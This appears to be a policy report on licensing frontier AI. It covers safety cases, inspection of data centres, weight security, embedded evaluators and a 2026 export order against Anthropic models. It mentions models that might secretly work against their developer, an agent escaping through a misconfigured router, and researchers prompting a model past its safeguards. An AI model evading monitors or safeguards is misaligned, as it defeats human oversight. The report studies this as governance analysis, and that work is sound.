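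OpenAI's training guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. The check therefore comes after pre-training has given the model much of its knowledge. A licensing authority could require a second permit at the same point, since it would then have a partly trained model to examine.

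In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the Chinese journalist 卜 describes the procedure. The documents must cover how the company trains the model to behave as intended, contains it and monitors it. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent, and the training team has to reply. Each senior reviewer, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can veto the run. If the company later discovers a flaw that undermines the case, it must be ready to pause all affected training immediately.

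A government authority could copy most of this, especially the written dissent. At OpenAI, though, everyone with a veto works for the company that would be applying. OpenAI has called for binding rules but not for licensing. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) announced on 9 September that OpenAI wanted mandatory national safety regulation based on what models can do. Two weeks later, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reported that the company did not intend its proposed international standards as a system for licensing or approving models.

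The perplexity thresholds that OpenAI proposed in November would also require proof of safeguards. The first threshold would depend on whether developers could reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

Outside researchers are cautious about what a safety case can establish today. In 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI* described the method as being at an early stage. Long, who studies safety assurance at the University of York, wrote in November 2026 that it was still unclear how to apply the engineers' methods to advanced AI, or whether they work. He thinks trying to apply them immediately raises unsolved scientific questions about how intelligent systems behave. Mowshowitz believes OpenAI's full list would be a great improvement, but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced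 system.

The work of Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, shows which claims are easier to check. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that it will assess four claims about whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company:

- Training did not reward models for subverting the developer's intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
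- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Assessors can check the claim about internal use against stored records, although a well-hidden attempt might not show up in them. The claim about detection is harder to check, because it concerns what would happen if a model tried something it may never have tried. All four claims could be true of today's models but false of the next one. They also don't cover the risk that a model follows a terrorist's instructions.

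On this evidence, a safety case can reasonably support releasing a model whose abilities are well short of dangerous, and it can document that a company took particular precautions. It can't yet show that a model with dangerous abilities will stay under control.

### Doubts about approving AI like a drug

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), examined drug-style approval with Carson Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They doubt that a simple version of it would suit frontier AI, partly because the product is hard to define when a developer can keep altering it after approval.

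They also point to deep uncertainty about the harms. A drug trial can measure how many patients develop liver damage, but nobody knows all the ways a frontier model might do harm, or how likely each one is. The harms may also spread beyond the model's users, whereas a drug's side effects mostly fall on the people who take it. Finally, responsibility is divided among the developer, the companies that build products on the model and the people who use those products, so an approval addressed to the developer may not address the cause of a harm.

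Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work. They expect better tests, and experience with other kinds of AI regulation, to help with some of these problems. The difficulty is what to do until then, since dangerous models may arrive before the better tests are ready.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes principles, such as that frontier systems should be safe and secure, from rules, such as that developers must test for dangerous abilities by a given protocol. Rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they can quickly become outdated and encourage box-ticking. The paper recommends starting mainly with principles and turning them into rules as knowledge grows. Meanwhile, it says, regulators and outside experts should closely watch how developers apply the principles, and the regulator's expertise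 should be built up urgently.

This approach resembles the British nuclear site licence, and it lets a developer adopt a better safeguard without waiting for officials to rewrite the law.

Schuett and colleagues state that their recommendation assumes, among other things, that regulators have limited expertise and that they are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. These may both be true, but they are in tension, because an official who knows too little to write a test may also struggle to find the flaw in a long safety case. The plan therefore depends on recruiting experts urgently.

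Principles also work better for supervising a company than for deciding an application. A supervisor can ask for improvements over several years, but a licensing official has to approve or reject a particular model, and the principle that it should be safe doesn't settle a close case. Some requirements could be rules from the start, as Schuett and colleagues accept. For instance, rules could require a developer to keep tamper-proof records of its agents' actions and to retest a model whenever it gives the model a major new tool.

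### When safety can be neither shown nor disproved

The FDA faced this problem in 1960, when a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States. If the FDA didn't reject a drug within 60 days, the company could sell it. Frances Kelsey, the official in charge, couldn't prove that thalidomide was dangerous. But she found the evidence of its safety inadequate and repeatedly asked for more, until doctors abroad linked the drug to birth defects. In 1962 Congress extended the deadline to 180 days and required clinical trials of safety and effectiveness.

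Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the US market even though the law at the time approved a drug automatically if the FDA didn't object by a deadline. An AI licensing law should require explicit approval, so that an overworked office doesn't approve a model by missing a deadline. Amodei's proposed veto has the same weakness as the old drug law, because a model could go ahead if the government failed to act.

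Refusing every uncertain application would keep many harmless models off the market. Suppose a year's unrestricted release of a model would bring $10 billion in benefits, and a disaster would cost $1 trillion. Release is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is below 1 per cent. If experts' estimates range from 0.1 to 5 per cent, the calculation could support either approving or refusing the release.

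A limited permit may resolve this deadlock. Suppose allowing only vetted organizations to use the model, on the developer's servers, would keep $3 billion of the benefits and make a disaster 20 times less likely. Even by the most pessimistic estimate, the expected loss would be 0.05 ÷ 20 × $1 trillion, or $2.5 billion, which is less than the benefits, so the permit would be worthwhile. These figures are invented, and a real authority would have to argue over each of them, but the reasoning supports choosing steps the authority can reverse.

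For a model whose safety is in doubt, the authority could therefore grant a short permit for restricted use, with monitoring and an expiry date. The developer would have to use that time to collect the missing evidence. The authority should refuse permission to publish the weights until the doubt is resolved, because publication can't be undone. It should also refuse restricted use if the main danger is that the model will escape the developer's control, since vetting customers does not reduce that danger.

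The same reasoning applies before training, when less evidence is available. If a forecast is uncertain but the containment is sound, the authority could allow training up to a checkpoint and then reassess. If the containment itself is in doubt, the developer can't safely gather better evidence and should have to fix the containment before training.

This would let most applicants proceed in some form. But for the most capable models, the missing evidence might never become available. If the legislature wants a ban, it should enact one openly. Otherwise, it has to tell the authority how much unproven risk to accept, because that can't be determined from a safety case.

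## Inspecting the laboratory and the data centre

A uranium licence covers material at a known plant, but an AI developer may train a model in another company's data centre, test it from its own offices and run it for customers in a dozen buildings in several countries. Before inspectors can check the work, which is the fourth condition for licensing, lawmakers have to decide which of these places the licence covers.

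### Which site to license

In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) uses Microsoft and OpenAI to illustrate how separate licences could work. Microsoft would need a licence for each data centre used to train frontier models. OpenAI would need one licence to train a model in an approved centre and another to release it. Smith also considers a single licence with conditions for every stage. He warns against regulating release alone, because thieves could take a model's weights before its release.

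Separate licences put each duty on the company that controls the equipment, but the companies may dispute who is responsible when a failure involves both of them. If an agent escapes through a misconfigured router, for example, the owner of the building and the developer of the model may blame each other. Nuclear law holds the licensee responsible for its contractors' work, and an AI law could do the same.

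A single training run may also use several sites. Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models in 2023 across more than one data centre, and other companies have good reason to do the same when no single site has enough power. If a threshold applied to each building, one large run would count as several small ones. The European chemical rules add up the substances on a site for a similar reason, and an AI law could add up the computing done for a run across all its sites. The developer would report the whole run and where it took place, the data centre owners would report their shares, and the shares should add up to the developer's total.

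Computing rented abroad is harder to inspect, because an American inspector has no right to enter a building in another country. The licensing authority could require, as a condition of the licence, that a company train frontier models only where inspectors have access.

### What an inspector could check

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came close to an inspection checklist. Developers had to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, the physical and digital security around the training, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and the results of safety tests. Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the order before the rule was final.

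The order set the threshold for clusters at 10²⁰ operations a second, which is about the combined rated speed of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At 40 per cent of that speed, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days.

Inspectors could count the chips, or check the owner's count against the electricity bill. Based on Sastry and colleagues' figures, 100,000 of the leading chips of 2024 would draw about 125 megawatts before cooling. An owner who reported 20,000 chips but used that much power would need to explain the difference. But the bill can't show what the chips were doing, because they use electricity in much the same way whether they are training a model or answering customers' questions.

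For that, the inspector needs records of which jobs ran on which chips. A cluster of 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose the records show 40 million for serving customers, 24 million for a declared training run and 7 million for experiments and repairs. That leaves one million chip-hours unaccounted for, or about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip. This is far too little for a frontier training run, but nearly 3,000 times the compute in the earlier distillation example. This kind of accounting could therefore reveal a large undeclared run but not a small one.

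An operator's records are weaker evidence than uranium accounts, because the inspector can only check them against each other and has no material to weigh. Better tools might help. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the government to speed up the development of technology that lets parties who distrust each other verify what AI systems are doing. They also want it to see more of how companies automate AI research, though they oppose any new regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused.

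At the developer's offices, the inspector could read the plans and full transcripts of safety tests and rerun some of them. The useful records of internal deployment show which model versions employees and agents used, with what tools and permissions, and what went wrong. Outsiders seldom see such records. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet tested that allegation. An inspector with access to the incident log could have counted any such incidents as they happened.

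### How well the weights are guarded

Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND published the best-known scale for the security of model weights in 2024. They listed 38 ways of attacking a developer to get the weights and defined five security levels, according to the attackers each should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Approximate size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person for several days, up to $1,000 |
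| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and dishonest employees | Ten people for several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies | 100 people for a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people for several years, up to $1 billion |

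RAND judged that no company could yet reach SL5, and that getting there would take help from national security agencies and years of research. The lower levels involve more familiar measures, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights, letting fewer employees access them and hiring hackers to look for weaknesses, all of which an inspector can check.

Uranium is assigned a security category according to the material that could be stolen, while RAND's levels depend on who might attempt the theft. A licence would therefore need a rule stating which security level a model of a given ability requires. Some companies have written such rules for themselves, and Painter (2025) discusses them in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*. In 2025 Anthropic promised to add new protections before releasing any model that could help a "moderately-resourced state program" develop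 chemical or biological weapons, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. The company had already said it would search its offices for hidden surveillance devices.

American nuclear power stations and Category I sites must also be able to defeat a "design basis threat", a largely secret description of the attackers' numbers, weapons and inside help. Mock attackers test the guards about every three years. But the regulations don't require a power company to defend its reactors against a foreign government, because that is a job for the armed forces. Foreign governments are among the most likely thieves of model weights, and they can attack without sending anyone across the border. A licence requiring SL4 or SL5 would make a software company defend against foreign governments, which American law doesn't require of a nuclear power company,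 so the government would probably have to provide some of the defence itself.

A terabyte of model weights can leave a data centre through a 10-gigabit connection in about 13 minutes. If the operator limits outgoing traffic to one megabit a second, the same transfer takes about three months, which gives security staff time to notice. Anthropic announced limits on outgoing traffic in 2025, and an inspector could test such limits by trying to send out a large, harmless file. They suit a training cluster better than a data centre that serves millions of customers and has to send out a lot of data. They also do little to stop an agent from attacking other companies' computers, because the commands for an attack need very little data, so inspectors would have to check the agent's network permissions separately.

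InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next frontier model from November to January, partly to protect the weights better. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. A licensing authority could inspect before training begins, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does before an enrichment plant receives its first uranium.

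### Resident inspectors and bank examiners

An annual visit would miss most of what happens at a company that changes its models every few weeks. Supporters of placing examiners inside the company, with continuing access, can point to two main precedents.

The NRC has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear power stations since the late 1970s, normally at least two to a site. They go to the plant every working day, walk around it, read the control room logs and attend the operators' meetings. The NRC pays them, forbids them to own shares in the companies they inspect and moves them to another site after seven years at most. The two American fuel plants that handle Category I quantities of uranium also have resident inspectors. The inspectors don't run the plant, but if they find something seriously wrong, they raise it with the operator and their own managers, and the NRC can order a shutdown.

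Inspectors stationed at a plant can still miss its faults. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining. The NRC had inspectors at the site, and later concluded that it had missed several signs of the problem.

Banks are the closer comparison in some ways, because much of what examiners study is in computer records. In 2012 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, had about 65 examiners working inside JPMorgan Chase who could look into almost any of its affairs. That year one of the bank's offices in London lost about $6 billion on credit derivative trades whose risks the examiners hadn't understood in time.

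Examiners can also find a problem and fail to get it fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 outstanding warnings from its supervisors at the Federal Reserve. The Fed's review found that supervisors had been too slow to force the bank to act. An embedded examiner is therefore useful only if someone with the power to stop the work acts quickly on the examiner's findings.

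### What the companies have agreed to

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, citing bank supervisors as a precedent. Every frontier company would give an outside team "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how the company trained its models as well as the finished product. Anthropic immediately committed to this and called on governments to require it of other frontier companies. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that the evaluators would get a desk, an entry badge, a company laptop, and the same permissions as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could publish without Anthropic's editorial control, though Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not findings it merely disliked.

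Sam Altman replied that evaluators with employee-like access were a good idea and that OpenAI would have them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. OpenAI had already tried something more limited that summer, when METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, each sent one researcher to study OpenAI's system for monitoring agents. OpenAI staff accompanied them, and the computers the researchers used never left the building. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws they found in safeguards already in use, but the evaluators have not verified this.

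The promises proved harder to turn into contracts. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted anonymously in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking a right to approve whole reports. Ten days later, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had offices, company computers and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organizations. The published terms vary a good deal:

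| Evaluator and company | People or time | Terms of publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | One researcher each, three weeks | A broad summary, with redactions the evaluators could not disclose |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six people | No veto on findings; METR may publicly question redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve |
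| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

METR's access at Anthropic comes closest to what Amodei promised. Apollo may publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to and often approves each member of an evaluator's team. By contrast, a nuclear plant's operator has no say in which inspectors the NRC sends, and those inspectors can go where the plant's own workers go.

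The OpenAI agreements also leave out much of what a licence would cover. They concern whether models behave as intended and whether OpenAI would notice if they didn't. Mowshowitz points out that none of them provides for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the evaluators' main purpose in Amodei's proposal. The announced tasks don't include testing how well OpenAI protects its weights from theft, either. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes both safety and security practices in what outsiders should assess.

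Some of the companies' reluctance is understandable. An evaluator who sees how Anthropic trains its models could take valuable ideas to a rival, but the same information may be necessary for judging the risk. An inspector who can't learn how many parameters a model has can't use the formula C = 6ND to check its training compute, and must rely on chip-hours instead. The companies have discussed having staff watch evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also sees intellectual property as a reason the companies have not given full employee-like access.

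Government inspectors would have an advantage in protecting companies' trade secrets, because a federal employee who reveals them commits a crime. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has handled classified centrifuge designs for decades. But an office that held the secrets of every frontier developer would attract spies, so it would need security at least as good as the security it required of the developers.

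Money also threatens the evaluators' independence. Anthropic named Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Banks and nuclear operators also pay for their own supervision, but their fees go to a regulator they can't replace.

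Employees must also feel free to talk to inspectors. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, one of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. A licensing law could protect employees who answer an inspector's questions, as American nuclear law does.

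None of the published agreements gives an evaluator the power to stop training or a release. Amodei's later principles for legislation would leave that power to the government. This follows the nuclear arrangement, but the government would have to act much faster. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful attack on the British test network took 15.4 hours, so an agent could complete an attack between an examiner's report one afternoon and a meeting the next afternoon. An AI authority would need an official on call who could order an immediate halt, and controls that automatically cut an agent's connection.

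### Who would do the inspecting

The evaluators are few and have a great deal to read. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs as saying that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Krell contrasted METR's team with the many resident examiners at large banks. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack partly supports his view. According to Mother Jones, three outside researchers had six days in all at OpenAI, and had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that the agents' judgement was significantly worse than a human researcher's.

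Governments have more people, though few of them work on frontier AI. The approximate figures below are from 2025 for the NRC and Britain's AI Security Institute, and from the 2026 budget for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI):

| Body | Annual budget | Staff | Can refuse permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | About $950 million | About 2,800 | Yes |
| AI Security Institute | About £66 million | Over 100 technical staff | No |
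| CAISI | Up to $10 million | Probably a few dozen | No |

The NRC oversees more than 90 power reactors and thousands of other uses of nuclear material, so an authority for five to ten AI companies wouldn't need to be as large. If it gave each company as many examiners as JPMorgan had in 2012, it would need between 325 and 650 examiners. Two resident inspectors and a few visiting specialists for each company would add up to well under 100 people, but even that is probably more than CAISI employs.

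CAISI also started from a weak position in 2026. In 2024 the agency, then called the US AI Safety Institute, had tested an Anthropic model jointly with its British counterpart, under a voluntary agreement described in FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay, the former White House adviser Dean Ball writes that senior officials dismissed CAISI's new head, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, within days of hiring him. The rest of the staff were reportedly under orders to stop work for much of that spring's crisis over models with strong hacking abilities.

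A licensing authority could raise the money quite easily by charging AI developers. The NRC recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, and charges each power reactor about $5 million a year. If ten AI developers paid $20 million each, the authority would have $200 million, or twenty times CAISI's allocation. That fee would be small compared with Anthropic's reported commitments to computing infrastructure, which average more than $50 billion a year.

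Finding qualified people would be harder. Smith notes that most of them work for the companies or at universities. Most federal salaries stop at about $200,000, well below what a frontier developer pays an experienced researcher. An inspector would also have to give up any shares in the companies, which might be worth millions. Smith suggests that contractors could fill some of the gap, and that the Energy Department could draw on its national laboratories, which already have experts in large computers and nuclear secrets. He expects the authority to need its own specialists eventually.

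## Where governments can already withhold permission

The United States has no authority that licenses AI models, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department stopped two of them within hours. It used export controls, which were written mainly for goods, software and technical data that leave the country. Officials in China and the European Union have standing powers over AI models under laws that apply to every company.

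### From a voluntary scheme to an order

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models were capable enough to be covered. Developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, and work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days, but the White House shortened the period after lobbying, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

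Trump's order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, but the disclaimer applies only to the section that creates the voluntary scheme. Another section preserves agencies' existing legal powers, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organizations for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable past its safeguards and get it to identify software vulnerabilities, and their report reached the government.

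At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and explained how to apply for a licence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that night.

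Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organizations from the licence requirement for Mythos, along with the foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. He kept the restrictions on Fable. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he also reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models the same day but released them only to a small group of partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the government had asked for the limited release and knew who the partners were. A Bloomberg report cited in The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet* put their number at about 20. Park's *The Federal Gate* reports that Sam Altman told his staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI complied but objected to making this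 the normal procedure, because it kept the best tools from developers, businesses and the people who defend computer networks.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the 12 June controls entirely. He wrote that Anthropic had addressed the risks "in close coordination with the US government", according to Frenkel and Swanson of the New York Times. Fable was available to the public again the next day.

### Whether using a model is an export

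Lutnick claimed two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites an export control expert who believed the Commerce Department had never used this power before. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military intelligence service.

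The department imposes such requirements by sending a company an "is informed" letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, it has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. Lawfare called the legal framework for the Anthropic order at least plausible on its face. It also noted that a letter takes effect immediately, without the public comment a new regulation would need.

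The order's breadth is harder to defend. The Harvard Law Review points out that the military intelligence regulation concerns a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Lutnick's order covered foreign nationals from every country, so an engineer in Toronto lost access to Fable because of a risk that the regulation associates with countries such as Russia and China.

Treating the engineer's use of Fable as an export was also new. When she sends a question, a computer in an American data centre runs the model and sends back an answer, so the weights never leave the building. The Commerce Department had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export unless the user also receives source code or controlled technology. Mayer Brown notes that companies have widely relied on these opinions, which are still on the department's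 website, and that Congress was considering a bill to add remote access to the export law. Such a bill would probably be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

Export law covers some transfers within the country. Under the "deemed export" rule, an American company that shows controlled technical data to a Chinese engineer in California has exported it to China. Lutnick applied the rule to the models, so Anthropic's foreign employees could not use them either. But the rule applies to controlled technology, which the law defines as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. A drawing of a centrifuge rotor qualifies because it helps someone make a centrifuge. Lutnick did not identify the item that Fable or Mythos was needed to develop, produce or use.

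In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) traces the underlying problem to the difference between access and possession. Export controls assume that a thing moves from one country to another, but a company that sells access to a model keeps the model and lets foreigners use it. A licensing law could avoid this problem by regulating the model's release directly.

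The courts never decided whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American start-up with employees in Canada, had built its litigation software on Fable. It sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the department's powers, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access. Its lawyer Diana Shutzer maintained that the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", as quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Without a ruling, the department can claim the same authority again, and another customer would have to bring a new case.

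### Why the government acted

Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. But a person close to Anthropic told reporters that the government had tested Fable beforehand and approved its release. Both sources were anonymous and had an interest in the matter. Their accounts could both be true if one agency approved the release and another wanted to stop it.

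In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, testified to Congress about the order. Asked about reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler attributed the government's technical assessments to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Another explanation for the order was that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, cautions that this claim came from a single source and that Anthropic denied the government had ever raised it.

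These explanations call for different remedies. A better filter would fix a flaw in Fable's safeguards but do little about spies who already had access to Mythos. To deal with them, Anthropic would need to vet its customers more carefully. If the government needed time to patch its own computers, only a delay would help. Anthropic mainly trained a new filter, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to new models. The outcome fits the first explanation best, although the agencies also got more than two weeks to work on their defences.

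Anthropic argued that the flaw was too small to justify the order. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, described a handful of minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic later disclosed that Fable had in one case also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. But Anthropic found that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own testers' findings give little support to the order.

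Whether Anthropic's comparison settles the matter depends on what the government was trying to control. Hoefer distinguishes a rule based on added risk, which restricts a model only if it gives an adversary something new, from a rule based on capability, which restricts any model with the dangerous ability. Under the added-risk rule, the order was a mistake if Kimi could do the same work. The comparison is irrelevant under the capability rule, which Hoefer takes seriously because nobody can take back an ability that has spread. The capability rule is also easier to administer, since officials don't need to know what every other model can do, but it could cover nearly every frontier model.

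There is a better case for the order than the Amazon report alone provides. Fable runs on the same model as Mythos, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. A minor gap in the safeguards might have been a sign of larger ones, and Anthropic conceded that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. On this reasoning, the government stopped Fable because of the abilities the next flaw might unlock. But nobody in the administration made that argument publicly, and a small gap is weak evidence of a large one in a system designed to refuse many harmless requests as a margin of safety.

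The order also took the models away from people who were using them for defence. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, the Miami Herald reported. In The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, called export control "very poorly suited" to the purpose because it cut off allied governments just when they were supposed to be strengthening their networks. The European Union had negotiated for weeks to get access to Mythos and lost it within days. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, found the order "baffling" from an administration willing to sell more advanced chips to China.

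R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. That is a good objection to controls on software that people can copy, but it applies less well here because Anthropic's servers were a chokepoint, and both models were offline by midnight. But Anthropic couldn't separate foreigners from Americans, so a rule written for foreigners cut off access for Americans too.

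### How the order compares with a proper licence

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by ARI, a policy group that wants binding federal rules, calls the government's June actions "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". The export order fits the definition of a licence because Anthropic needed permission to continue and the government could refuse it. But the order lacked most of what a company or a court needs to judge whether such a decision is right.

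CAISI already tested frontier models, but Hoefer points out that the government had published no standard for which findings would lead to which restrictions. Six days after the order, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to grant a licence or lift the requirement, who would decide, and whether he had tested other companies' models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) answers such questions in its regulations before a company applies.

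Anthropic could apply for a licence, and the State, Defense and Energy departments would normally have reviewed the application. But Kessler testified that the letter imposing the requirement neither needed nor received their review. Negotiations led Lutnick to withdraw the requirement instead of granting a licence, so other developers have no decided application to learn from.

An appeal would have been difficult. The 2018 Act exempts export control decisions from the statute under which companies usually challenge federal agencies in court, so a company has to make a harder argument, for instance that the agency lacked the power to make the decision. The export regulations generally let a company appeal to the under secretary in charge of the bureau, who was then Kessler, but his superior, Lutnick, had signed the letter.

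The NRC can also act without notice in an emergency, so the speed of the order was not in itself a defect. But the NRC acts against a hazard defined in its rules, and it has to explain its order and offer a hearing. Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence of the flaw. It had already accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process set by statute, so its complaint was about how the government used the power.

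OpenAI had even less protection because it received a request, not an order, so it had no legal document to challenge and no rule stating when the restriction would end. The request came two weeks after the Anthropic order. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the voluntary route. A company that hears this will reasonably treat the voluntary scheme as compulsory.

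### The abandoned rule on model weights

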